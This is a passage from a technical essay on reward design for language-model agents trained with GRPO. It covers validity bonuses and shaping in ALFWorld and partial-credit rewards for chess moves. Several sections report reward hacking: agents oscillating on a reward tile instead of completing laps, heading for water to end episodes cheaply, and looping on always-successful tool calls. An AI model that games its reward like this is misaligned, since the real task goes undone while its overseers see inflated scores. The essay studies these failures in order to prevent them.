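These figures have to be kept separate for each state, because an average that looks safe can hide states where the policy never picks the best action. A policy that averages 45% might pick the best action 45% of the time in every state, or 90% of the time in half of the states and never in the other half.

Observing rare actions takes many samples. Eight samples have only about an 8% chance of including an action with a probability of 1%, and a 95% chance takes about 300. If the model answers without reasoning, software can instead calculate the probability of every listed command from the model's token probabilities, which is more precise and usually takes less compute.

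For GRPO, the designer can also split the samples into groups of the planned size and calculate their advantages without updating the model. The designer can then multiply each command's average advantage by its probability to see which logits would grow fastest once rescaling is taken into account.

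## Can a bonus for valid actions change which policy is best?

A validity bonus of 0.1 can't change which action is best in a single decision, but over a whole episode it may give the highest score to a policy that never finishes the task.

Suppose an ALFWorld agent earns 1 for completing its task and 0.1 for every valid command, including the last. If it completes the task at step 10, the episode ends with a total reward of 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2. If it instead types `look` 50 times, it earns 5. If it delays completion until step 50, it earns 6.

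### How small must the bonus be?

Write $R$ for the success reward, $b$ for the bonus, $H$ for the step limit and $n$ for the step at which the agent could finish. Without discounting, finishing beats looping to the end if

$$
R+nb>Hb,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b<\frac{R}{H-n}.
$$

The bonus per step must be less than the success reward divided by the number of steps saved by finishing early. With 40 steps saved and a success reward of 1, the bonus has to stay below 0.025. With a success reward of 10, which Wang used in the Dark Room study, the limit rises to 0.25. A bonus of 0.1 is small enough in that case, since success at step 10 earns 11 and looping until step 50 earns 5.

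GRPO makes the switch at this limit abrupt. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds at step 10 and the other three repeat valid actions without succeeding. With a bonus of 0.02, the successful attempt earns 1.2 and the others earn 1 each, so GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. With a bonus of 0.03, the successful attempt earns 1.3 and the others earn 1.5 each. The advantages become −1.73 and +0.58, so training discourages the only attempt that succeeded.

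Discounting helps a little, because the agent collects most of the loop's reward late. The limit becomes

$$
b<\frac{R\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{H-n})}.
$$

A stricter requirement is that finishing now beats finishing one step later, which holds only if $b<R(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. The table gives both limits for an agent that could finish at step 10 of 50.

| The bonus must stay below this for | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.95$ |
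|---|---|---|---|
| finishing to beat looping, $R=1$ | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.060 |
| finishing to beat looping, $R=10$ | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| finishing now to beat finishing later, $R=1$ | 0 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| finishing now to beat finishing later, $R=10$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Without discounting, any positive bonus for valid actions rewards the agent for delaying success. That is tolerable if only success within 50 steps matters, but the extra steps waste computation and leave too few steps to recover from a late mistake.

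These limits also assume that the agent knows how to finish. An agent that is still learning makes invalid moves when it tries something, and each one forfeits a bonus that `look` would have earned. If trying costs $m$ invalid commands on average and leads to success at step $n$ with probability $p$, it pays off only if

$$
p\,\bigl(R-(H-n)b\bigr)>mb .
$$

A bonus of 0.02 is below the limit of 0.025, but with five invalid commands per attempt, attempting the task earns more than looping only if the agent succeeds more than 50% of the time. With a bonus of 0.01, a success rate of about 8% is enough. So if the success reward is 1, a designer should set the bonus well below the limit.

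### Is a penalty for invalid actions the same thing?

For a single decision, a bonus of 0.1 for valid actions and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid ones are interchangeable, because the difference in reward between any two actions is the same under both. The same holds for episodes of fixed length. If the bonus or penalty has size $b$ and an episode has $n$ steps, $k$ of them invalid, the bonuses add up to $b(n-k)$ and the penalties to $-bk$. The difference is $bn$, which is the same for every attempt when $n$ is fixed.

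When success ends the episode early, $n$ varies, and the two rewards can rank the same attempts differently.

| Attempt | Bonus of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 valid commands, no success | 5 | 0 |
| 50 commands, 20 of them invalid, no success | 3 | −2 |
| success at step 10, all commands valid | 2 | 1 |
| success at step 10, three commands invalid | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Both failures score higher than both successes under the bonus but lower under the penalty, because a loop of admissible commands earns nothing under the penalty. *GTR* (2025), which trains a model on images of ALFWorld's rooms, uses the same scale as Zhai and colleagues, with 50 points for the goal and minus 1 for an inadmissible command. Even an agent that issued 49 inadmissible commands before reaching the goal on its fiftieth would score 1, compared with 0 for an agent that looped through admissible ones.

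A designer who prefers a bonus can fix it by also awarding it for each step left unused when an attempt succeeds early. Success at step 10 then earns an extra 40 × 0.1 = 4, and every attempt's total is 5 higher than under the penalty.

Penalties have a trap of their own if failure can also end an episode early. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on small grid worlds described in text. In one of them the agent has to cross an island, each step costs 1 point, and stepping into water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water, since a short failure cost less than a long one. They also seemed to mistake water for the goal. ALFWorld has no such exit, and a penalty restricted to invalid commands doesn't charge for time as such. (Whether penalties train better agents is a question for experiments.)

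### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known case of an agent looping for extra reward comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal without losing any on the other half.

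This kind of addition to the task reward is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe whatever the task. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which usually estimates how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$
F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).
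$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it moves back. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, illustrates this with a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100. Every move has a reward of −1. If each move towards the goal also earns 3, one step forward and one step back give a net reward of 1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. If instead each position has a potential 3 higher than the one before, the step back loses an extra 3, and the round trip loses 2 overall, as it did before shaping.

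The same cancellation works on any route. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),
$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent can't influence that, since it depends only on where the episode started.

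It follows that potential-based shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged, which is Ng and colleagues' theorem. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal, because the shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount. The potential can be inaccurate, but it must be zero at the end of an episode, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses for tasks of limited length. In ALFWorld, running out of steps also ends the episode, so an agent that reaches step 50 with the clean cloth in its hand has to lose whatever reward it earned for picking it up.

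The guarantee is that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but training may still not find that policy. If GRPO scores whole attempts by their discounted return, the shaping has no effect. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so the shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each, and GRPO subtracts it again with the mean. A group in which every attempt fails therefore still gives no training signal. Comparing actions taken from the same state, as Feng and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because the shaping shifts all the returns from that state equally. Shaping can speed up methods that learn from single steps, such as those that train a second model to predict future reward. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a study of software that controls language-model agents, proves a version of the theorem but sets the potential to zero in its experiments and rewards only the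 final result.

The theorem doesn't cover the prediction reward in the Dark Room study, though that reward resembles safe shaping. Wang points out that the reward's potential was a score for the agent's own predictions, so it depended on the policy as well as the state.

### Why a flat validity bonus is not safe shaping

In ALFWorld, `inventory` and a failed attempt to put the cloth in the cabinet both leave the state unchanged, so potential-based shaping gives them the same extra reward whatever the potential $\Phi$. A validity bonus gives 0.1 to the first and nothing to the second, so no $\Phi$ can reproduce it. Without discounting, potential-based shaping also gives zero total extra reward for opening and then closing a drawer, while the bonus gives 0.2.

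With discounting, every step around a loop can earn a reward even under safe shaping, but no policy raises its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a cycle earns no shaping reward. For example, let $\gamma=0.99$ and give every state except the end a potential of −10. Each ordinary step then earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, which looks like a flat bonus. The step that finishes the task earns a shaping reward of 10, because it leads to a potential of zero. Earning 0.1 per step forever is also worth 10 at this discount, so the agent loses nothing by finishing.

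This lump sum is the discounted form of the earlier repair, rewarding unused steps. With a step limit and no discounting, the *HarnessMDP* version of the theorem allows the potential to depend on the step number. Setting the potential to $-b$ times the number of steps left gives a reward of $b$ per step, plus $b$ for every step that an early finish saves. After this correction, the validity bonus acts only as a penalty for invalid actions.

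That penalty isn't potential-based either, and Ng and colleagues proved that any such addition may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. But the penalty is often harmless. In a household where some optimal policy never needs an invalid command, that policy incurs no penalty and remains optimal. The exception is again an environment with hidden facts, such as whether a chest is locked, where a large enough penalty can make it best never to try opening the chest.

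### Can the shaping depend on the action?

A potential attached to states can't express "this command is valid here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the idea to potentials that depend on the action as well. In one version, called look-ahead advice, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then $a'$ in the next state $s'$ receives

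$$
F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a).
$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 0.1 for valid actions and 0 for invalid ones. Without discounting, typing `look` repeatedly no longer accumulates a bonus, because each repeat earns 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

The extra rewards from any step onwards add up to $-\Phi(s,a)$, where $a$ is the action the agent takes at that step. A valid action therefore appears 0.1 *worse* than it is. To correct this, the agent must add the advice back when it chooses, by picking the action with the highest value of

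$$
Q'(s,a)+\Phi(s,a),
$$

where $Q'(s,a)$ is its estimate of the shaped return after taking $a$ in $s$. The advice then works as an initial preference. An agent that has learned nothing yet, with all its estimates at zero, picks valid actions first, and experience gradually replaces the advice.

A language model trained with GRPO has no such estimates to correct. Adding only the reward half of the method would mildly discourage valid commands. The other half would need software that favours valid commands while the model is choosing, so the list of valid actions would have to be available then, not only during grading.

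### What the ideal partial credit would be

The theorem holds for any potential, but one choice stands out. The *optimal value* $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can get from state $s$. Use it as the potential and add the ordinary task reward $r$. The expected credit for an action is then

$$
\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma V^*(s')\bigr]-V^*(s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),
$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal action gets exactly zero. Any other action gets a negative number equal to the value it throws away. This is an advantage measured against the best possible action rather than against an average.

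An agent that always takes the action with the highest credit is optimal, so it never needs to look further ahead. This also makes the credit suitable for grading single decisions, unlike credit from an arbitrary potential.

In the cloth task, suppose the agent is at the sink with the clean cloth, cabinet 1 is closed, and plenty of steps remain. The agent needs three more commands to go to the cabinet, open it, and put the cloth in. With a success reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the state has value 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

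| Command | Commands needed afterwards | Ideal credit | Flat validity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| `go to cabinet 1` | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| `inventory` | 3 | −0.045 | 0.1 |
| `go to countertop 1` | 3 | −0.045 | 0.1 |
| `put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1` (fails) | 3 | −0.045 | 0 |
| `put cloth 1 in/on sinkbasin 1` | 4 | −0.088 | 0.1 |

The failed command wastes one step, the same as checking the inventory. Putting the cloth back in the sink is valid but wastes two, because the agent has to pick it up again. A validity bonus wrongly ranks putting the cloth back above the failed command. Without discounting, all five commands would get a credit of zero, because a wasted step does no harm while there is still time to finish.

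$V^*$ is hard to obtain, because knowing it in every state amounts to having solved the task. A demonstration gives the value only for states on the expert's route, and a learning agent spends much of its time in other states. Scores computed by software with access to the whole house would also penalize reasonable guesses, such as looking for the mug in the wrong cabinet first. The fair standard is the best value the agent could achieve given what it knows, which is much harder to compute.

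Some research assumes a teacher who already knows the optimal policy and its value function, as do the first two methods in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024). The third method lets the agent design its own rewards without a teacher. Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate instead. In a grid where a move in the chosen direction succeeds 80% of the time, they divided the remaining distance by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps to the goal, and used the negative of that number as the potential. They also tried half that value, since a wrong estimate can't change which policy is best. Text games rarely have such a simple measure of distance, though chess engines provide good estimates for chess.

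### Have language-model agents looped for valid actions?

Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show language-model agents looping for extra reward, but none links the looping to a bonus for admissible actions. The collapsed ALFWorld agents in Wang's study behaved much as such a bonus might encourage, issuing almost no invalid commands and repeating themselves a great deal, but their extra reward was for prediction.

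Çağatan and Zhao found behaviour like the bicycle's in language models. In their Boat Race world, the agent is meant to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini ended one episode by stepping onto an arrow and back off it until time ran out. Its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation, but it carried on. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned the same loop under GRPO. The two larger ones reached a reward of about 22, while a hidden score for real laps ended near 0 out of roughly 50. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did complete laps but earned only 24, so the reward barely favoured the intended behaviour.

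Even a very small bonus can change which policy is best. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for a small neural network that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The network learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a success reward of 1, by the formula above, looping should earn a higher return than finishing once it lasts about 70 steps longer.

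Two studies used rewards much closer to a validity bonus. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to repair software and gave it 0.1 points for each action that was correctly formatted and could be parsed, the loosest test of validity. The agent lost 2 points for never submitting a repair, 1 for submitting an empty one, and none for submitting a wrong one. At 0.1 points each, 20 extra valid actions would offset the penalty for never submitting. The share of tasks in which the agent submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training updates. However, the agent also received a second reward for individual steps, so we can't tell whether the format reward caused the fall.

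When step rewards were withheld from attempts with no repair or an empty one, the submission rate rose to 93.8%, but the agent still fixed only 0.2% of the bugs, the same as before training. This condition removes the reward for endless looping. But if the bonus is given only for full success, a group of attempts that all fail again provides no signal, which the bonus was meant to supply.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7B model to build slide presentations with software tools. Their step reward was the change in the presentation's quality, plus 0.01 for an action that succeeded and minus 0.02 for one that failed. They describe this as potential-based shaping, but only the change in quality has that form. In a longer training run, the model ended up repeatedly calling `review_deck`, a tool that always succeeds. A call that leaves the slides unchanged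 would still earn 0.01. They attribute the collapse to the policy drifting too far over 1,000 updates. They report no run without the action bonus, so the bonus is a plausible but unproven cause.

Other designers have guarded against such loops in advance. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 0.1 per valid tool call but caps the total at 1, while success and failure are 2 points apart, so a failed attempt can never outscore a successful one. A successful agent still gains by adding unnecessary calls until it reaches ten. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) rewards each distinct call only once per episode, and only if the call succeeds and does more than read information. In ALFWorld, that rule would remove the reward for repeating `look`, but an agent could still collect 0.1 for each kitchen cabinet it visited.

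A reward can also lengthen episodes even if it isn't given for each action. *ASTRA* (2026) tested a reward for recall alone, which grows as the agent covers more of the required work, with no penalty for unnecessary tool calls. The number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. Rewarding only precision, which penalizes unnecessary calls, made the agent do too little, and training also collapsed. Training was stable when the reward combined recall and precision.

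A loop in a trained agent is not, by itself, evidence that a validity bonus caused it. Dupty and colleagues report that agents trained with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld and WebShop tend to repeat invalid actions and to loop. A validity bonus might encourage the looping, but it would not encourage the invalid actions. They reduced both behaviors by penalizing actions that give no new information about the state. To show that a validity bonus causes looping, researchers would have to train the same agent with and without the bonus and compare how often each version repeats itself.

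## How finely should suboptimal moves be graded?

A validity bonus gives the same credit to every valid action except the best, whether the action nearly works or ruins the task. Chess allows finer grading because software can list every legal move and an engine can score each one. Researchers who train language models on chess usually grade single moves from stored positions, so a model can't collect more reward by prolonging a game. They have reached opposite conclusions about whether finer grading helps, mostly because they used different scales.

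Engines such as Stockfish score a position in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, and positive scores favour the side to move (*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, 2026). A score of +300 is an advantage of roughly three pawns. A move's *centipawn loss* is how far its score falls below the best move's score.

Centipawns exaggerate some differences, since a player who is nine pawns ahead wins almost as surely as one who is fifteen ahead. *Win probability* corrects for this. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, use the formula of the chess website Lichess, which converts a score of $c$ centipawns into

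$$
w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}} .
$$

An improvement from 0 to +300 raises the win probability from 50% to 75%, while one from +900 to +1,500 raises it only from 96.5% to 99.6%. A designer can also use only the order of the moves, by rewarding each move according to its rank or by giving full credit to the top few moves.

### Top moves and ranks

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, tried both on Qwen3-8B. The model first learned by imitation, from chess discussions and from answers by larger models that ended in one of Stockfish's three best moves. It then trained with a modified GRPO, giving eight answers per position, under the reward

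$$
R=0.1\,F+0.3\,L+0.6\,T .
$$

A correctly formatted answer scores 0.1 if the move is illegal, 0.4 if it is legal but outside Stockfish's top three, and 1 if it is in the top three.

They chose these weights after preliminary tests of three rewards, all starting from the same imitation-trained model.

| Reward | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Top move only | Outputs quickly lost their variety, then became erratic, and training collapsed |
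| Legal 0.2, top move 0.8 | Average reward went up and down without a clear trend |
| Format 0.1, legal 0.3, top move 0.6 | Average reward rose steadily, with the best results afterwards |

This is weaker evidence for a validity bonus than it looks, because the third reward both adds a format term and gives legality more weight than the second does. No run combined format and top moves without the legality term, so the format term may explain the difference.

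Liu, He and colleagues attribute the collapse under the first reward to how rarely the model earned it, but that may be only part of the cause. After imitation, the model picked a top-three move 23.4% of the time when the prompt listed the legal moves and 13.3% of the time when it didn't. If every position were equally hard, only about 12% of groups of eight would contain no top-three move with the list, and about 32% without it. Positions vary in difficulty, so both shares were probably higher, but many groups should still have contained a top-three move.

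The credit for a legal move is also larger than it looks. Among correctly formatted answers, an ordinary legal move scores a third of the way from an illegal move to a top one, compared with a tenth in ACT. In a group of eight with one top move, ordinary legal moves score above average if at least three answers are illegal. This could easily happen after imitation, when about a third of the model's moves were illegal if it had no list. By the end of training, only an eighth were illegal, so ordinary legal moves would usually have scored below average.

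In a separate test, Liu, He and colleagues replaced the legality and top-move terms with a reward for rank. With $N$ legal moves in the position, it was

$$
R=1-\frac{\text{rank}}{N}+0.1\,F ,
$$

so the worst legal move earned 0 and the best earned nearly 1, before the format term. This run used 10,000 positions, compared with 56,000 for the final model. The table gives percentages on 1,000 test positions, first with the legal moves listed in the prompt and then without.

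| Model | Legal moves | Top-three moves | Relative win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 100 | 14.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 96.2 / 9.8 | 13.4 / 2.1 | +1.8 / −79.5 |
| Imitation only | 96.9 / 66.3 | 23.4 / 13.3 | +15.1 / −22.1 |
| Imitation, then rank reward | 90.3 / 84.0 | 12.7 / 10.8 | −9.8 / −14.7 |
| Imitation, then final reward | 92.9 / 87.6 | 40.2 / 20.2 | +41.1 / −1.2 |

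The last column shows how far the chosen move's win probability was above or below the average for all legal moves in the position. An illegal move counts as −100%.

The rank reward undid what the model had learned by imitation. The model's share of top-three moves fell from 23.4% to 12.7%, slightly below random play. Illegal moves account for almost all of the −9.8 in the last column, because 9.7% of the answers were illegal and each counts as −100%. The remaining moves were therefore about as good as random legal ones. The model did get better at finding legal moves without the list, where its share of legal moves rose from 66.3% to 84.0%.

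Training on fewer positions could explain a small gain, but not worse performance than before training. Liu, He and colleagues suspect that only the few best moves are worth learning, and that rewarding the full order may let a model score well without learning them. The rank reward is still highest for the best move, so the problem must lie in how the model learns to choose it.

The final model's scores also need a caveat, because the test sample isn't neutral. Liu, He and colleagues chose the positions partly by how often this model had already found a top move in them. The test also counts the same top-three moves that the model was rewarded for. However, the model's relative win probability rose as well, so it didn't just learn to satisfy an arbitrary cut-off.

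### Win probability and exact matches

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, that a continuous reward worked better than an all-or-nothing one. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, in which the player has to find a particular sequence of moves that wins the game or gains an advantage.

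One version of each model received a reward of 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The other received a reward equal to the win probability after its move, estimated by a small neural network trained on 15 billion moves scored by Stockfish. That network solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles. Both versions also received rewards for correct formatting and for answering in English, and both were given a list of the legal moves.

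Exact matching failed completely on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Win probability worked on all three models and generally gave better results, but every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles. Hwang and colleagues say human experts solve 60% to 80%.

They doubt that a better reward would have helped much. Training two of the models on 1,000 worked examples from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning didn't raise the ceiling, and it made Llama worse. Before chess training, none of the models could write out the board correctly after one to five moves. The versions tuned to follow instructions picked the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, barely above chance. These were small models even in 2025, so the ceiling is weak evidence of how well current models play.

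### Why the studies seem to disagree

Both groups found problems with rewarding only success. Rewarding only top moves led to a collapse in *ChessArena*, and rewarding only the solution failed on two of Hwang and colleagues' three models. Their results for continuous rewards differ, but they tested different kinds, one based on rank and the other on win probability.

In an invented position with 31 legal moves, move A wins a piece, most other moves keep the game level, and the worst one loses the queen. The table uses a version of the rank reward that runs from exactly 1 to exactly 0, leaves out format rewards, and gives no reward for illegal moves.

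| Move | Rank | Engine score | Rank reward | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +300 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | +20 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| C | 16 | −20 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| D | 31 | −900 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| illegal | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Grading by rank gives move B almost as much credit as move A, even though B misses the winning move, and gives C far less credit than B, even though a player would hardly notice the difference. Grading by win probability gives B and C similar credit, and A much more.

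Now suppose that a group of eight answers contains A once, B three times, C three times and one illegal move. GRPO gives these advantages:

| Move | Answers | Advantage from rank | Advantage from win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.96 | +1.44 |
| B | 3 | +0.87 | +0.25 |
| C | 3 | −0.52 | +0.06 |
| illegal | 1 | −2.00 | −2.39 |

How fast a move becomes more likely depends on its probability times its advantage, the same product that can make a policy get stuck on a mediocre action. Under the rank reward, B gets 3/8 × 0.87 ≈ 0.32 and A only 1/8 × 0.96 ≈ 0.12, so training favours the move that misses the win. With win probability as the reward, A gets 0.18 and B 0.09. This could help explain why the rank reward in *ChessArena* didn't lead to top moves, though it doesn't explain why the model ended up playing at random.

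Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, compared the scales in a single setup, which removes most of the other differences. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 100,000 positions, listed the legal moves in every prompt, and tested on 10,000 puzzles. One reward was the rank formula from the invented position. Another was the engine's probability of winning, $p_W$, and a third was the *expected score*, which counts a draw as half a win:

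$$
\mu=p_W+\tfrac12\,p_D .
$$

The expected score gave the strongest learning curve. Its advantage over $p_W$ makes sense for a player in trouble. A move that draws 90% of the time and loses otherwise has an expected score of 0.45, but its $p_W$ is 0, the same as for a move that loses at once. (Lichess's "win probability" is 50% in a level position, so it is really closer to an expected score.)

So the failure in *ChessArena* is evidence against rewarding rank, not against continuous rewards in general. Several other differences also matter when comparing it with Hwang and colleagues' study:

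- **Comparison.** Hwang and colleagues compared their continuous reward with one that paid for a single move. Liu, He and colleagues compared theirs with a reward that already gave credit for legality and accepted three moves as best.
- **Positions.** A puzzle usually has one move that is much better than the rest, so win probabilities separate it clearly. *ChessArena* used positions from all stages of ordinary games, where many moves can be almost equally good.
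- **Starting model.** The *ChessArena* model had already learned from chess answers, so the rank reward could damage something useful. Hwang and colleagues started most of their runs from general-purpose models.
- **Legal moves in the prompt.** Hwang and colleagues always listed them, which leaves a legality reward little to teach. The list was optional in *ChessArena*, and the imitation-trained model's share of legal moves was 31 percentage points lower without it.

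The notation may also have made Hwang and colleagues' puzzles easier. They wrote moves in standard chess notation, which marks checks with "+" and checkmates with "#", so a model could solve some puzzles just by picking a marked move. Zhang and colleagues switched to plain coordinates such as `g1f3` to avoid such hints. But Hwang and colleagues used the same notation with both rewards, so the hints affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between the rewards.

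### When moves are almost equal

A finer scale is useful only down to the smallest difference the engine can reliably detect. Suppose all eight answers in a group are legal and score between +10 and +30 centipawns. Their win probabilities lie between 0.509 and 0.528, but GRPO would still scale these differences up to full-sized advantages. A slightly deeper engine search could reorder the moves, and training would then push the model in a different direction.

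*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* deals with engine noise by adding a *flat zone* to some of the rewards for the model's analysis. Small errors within this zone still get full reward, and beyond it the reward falls as the error grows. A designer could grade moves the same way, for example by giving full reward to any move within 20 centipawns of the best. In the invented position only A would qualify, but in the group with scores from +10 to +30 all eight moves would get full reward if +30 is the best score available. Their advantages would then be zero, which is reasonable when the moves are about equally good.

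A fixed top three can't adapt like this. In the invented position, B would get full reward even though it misses the winning move. In a quiet position, the fourth-best move would lose 0.6 points even if it were only one centipawn worse than the third.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) argues for the opposite approach, a plain right-or-wrong reward, on the grounds that simple rewards scale better and hand-made grades can introduce biases or give the model something to exploit. With this reward, reinforcement learning improved on supervised training by 7.2%. However, the best configuration differed from the others in keeping a penalty on drifting from the starting model and dropping a length-related reward term, neither of which tests whether graded moves would have done better or worse. The model had also learned from expert reasoning beforehand,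 so it probably found the right move often enough for a right-or-wrong reward to work.

### Adding legality or requiring it

A designer who grades quality still has to decide what to do about illegal moves. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, began by adding a legality term to a quality term when training Qwen3-14B. The model collected the easy reward for legality, and its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar concluded that in a sum, the easy goal can crowd out the hard one, and changed the reward to a *gate*:

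$$
R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the move is illegal or the answer unreadable}\\ e^{-\ell/120} & \text{if the move is legal}\end{cases}
$$

where $\ell$ is the centipawn loss. A false claim of checkmate also earns −1, and a correct one earns 1. A legal move earns about 0.66 if it loses 50 centipawns, 0.19 if it loses 200 and 0.02 if it loses 500.

Kshirsagar used the gate on two versions of the model, one that reasons in words and one that reasons partly in internal vectors. The prompt didn't list the legal moves.

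| Model | Legal moves | Matches engine's best move | False checkmate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, before RL | 38% | 9% | 28 |
| Reasoning in words, after RL | 52% | 10% | 0 |
| Partly internal reasoning, before RL | 48% | 10% | 19 |
| Partly internal reasoning, after RL | 61% | 9% | 0 |

These figures come from one training run per model and 100 test positions. In a repeat test on 1,000 positions, 56.7% of the last model's moves were legal, so its true gain is probably closer to nine points than thirteen.

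The gate made the models more likely to play legally but no more likely to find the best move. Among legal moves, the share that matched the engine's choice fell from 24% to 19% for the first version and from 21% to 15% for the second, though each figure rests on only nine or ten matching moves. On 42 positions where the second version played legally both before and after training, its typical move was as good after training as before. The gate may have prevented the decline Kshirsagar saw with the sum, but it didn't produce the improvement in move quality it was meant to allow.

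The gate is also less different from a sum than it appears. Leaving checkmate claims aside, write $L$ for legality, as before, and set the quality term to zero for illegal moves. The gated reward is then

$$
R=-1+L+L\,e^{-\ell/120}.
$$

The constant −1 has no effect under GRPO, which leaves one point for legality and up to one point for quality. *ChessArena*'s sum gives 0.3 for legality and up to 0.6 for quality, so it puts less relative weight on legality than the gate. Addition alone therefore can't explain why Kshirsagar's first reward failed. The weights, or the way that reward measured quality, must also have mattered.

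A gate does make a difference when a sum would reward something besides legality and quality, such as correct formatting. *ChessArena* gives 0.1 to a correctly formatted illegal move and nothing to gibberish, so a group containing only these two kinds of response still provides a training signal. Under Kshirsagar's gate, both earn −1, so the group provides no signal.

The designs are easier to compare on one scale, where an illegal move in the right format earns 0 and the best move earns 1. On this scale, B and C in the invented position get the following credit.

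| Reward | B, second best | C, ordinary | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *ChessArena*, top three | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rank | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Win probability | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Kshirsagar's gate | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Kshirsagar's gate separates A from B better than any of the other partial-credit rewards, yet the models didn't find the best move more often, probably because so many of their moves were illegal. If each answer in Kshirsagar's groups of four independently has a 48% chance of being legal, only about 5% of groups contain only legal moves, while 87% contain both kinds. In those mixed groups, the difference between legal and illegal moves dominates the advantages, so the model learns mainly to avoid illegal ones. Grading legal moves finely therefore helps little until the model plays legally most of the time.

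The exponential also punishes mistakes too harshly in positions that are already won. Kshirsagar counts a forced checkmate as 1,500 centipawns. A player who misses it but stays 900 centipawns ahead loses 600 and earns a reward of less than 0.01, even though the win probability drops only from 99.6% to 96.5%. A reward based on win probability would treat this as a small mistake, which it usually is.

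Another option is to teach legality first and quality second. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) does this in a board game small enough for software to calculate the best move in every position, so its labels contain no engine noise. Some models learn best moves from scratch, while others start from a version trained only to produce legal moves. The training also rewards legality and correct formatting, with all rewards weighted equally. If that includes the best-move reward, a legal, correctly formatted move that isn't the best earns two thirds of the maximum. A designer could reduce this large reward for a wrong answer in the second stage, once the model rarely plays illegally.

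### Credit for almost legal moves

Even illegal moves can receive partial credit. Frisoni and colleagues trained small chess models, each with about 50 million parameters, to imitate individual grandmasters. The models generate a move from the record of the game so far, without a list of legal moves. In a side experiment, the researchers added GRPO training with a reward for legality alone. They left out move quality because rewarding it would have pushed all the models towards the same engine-approved style.

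A legal move earned 1 and a badly written one −1. A well-written but illegal move $m$ earned

$$
0.5-d(m,m^*),
$$

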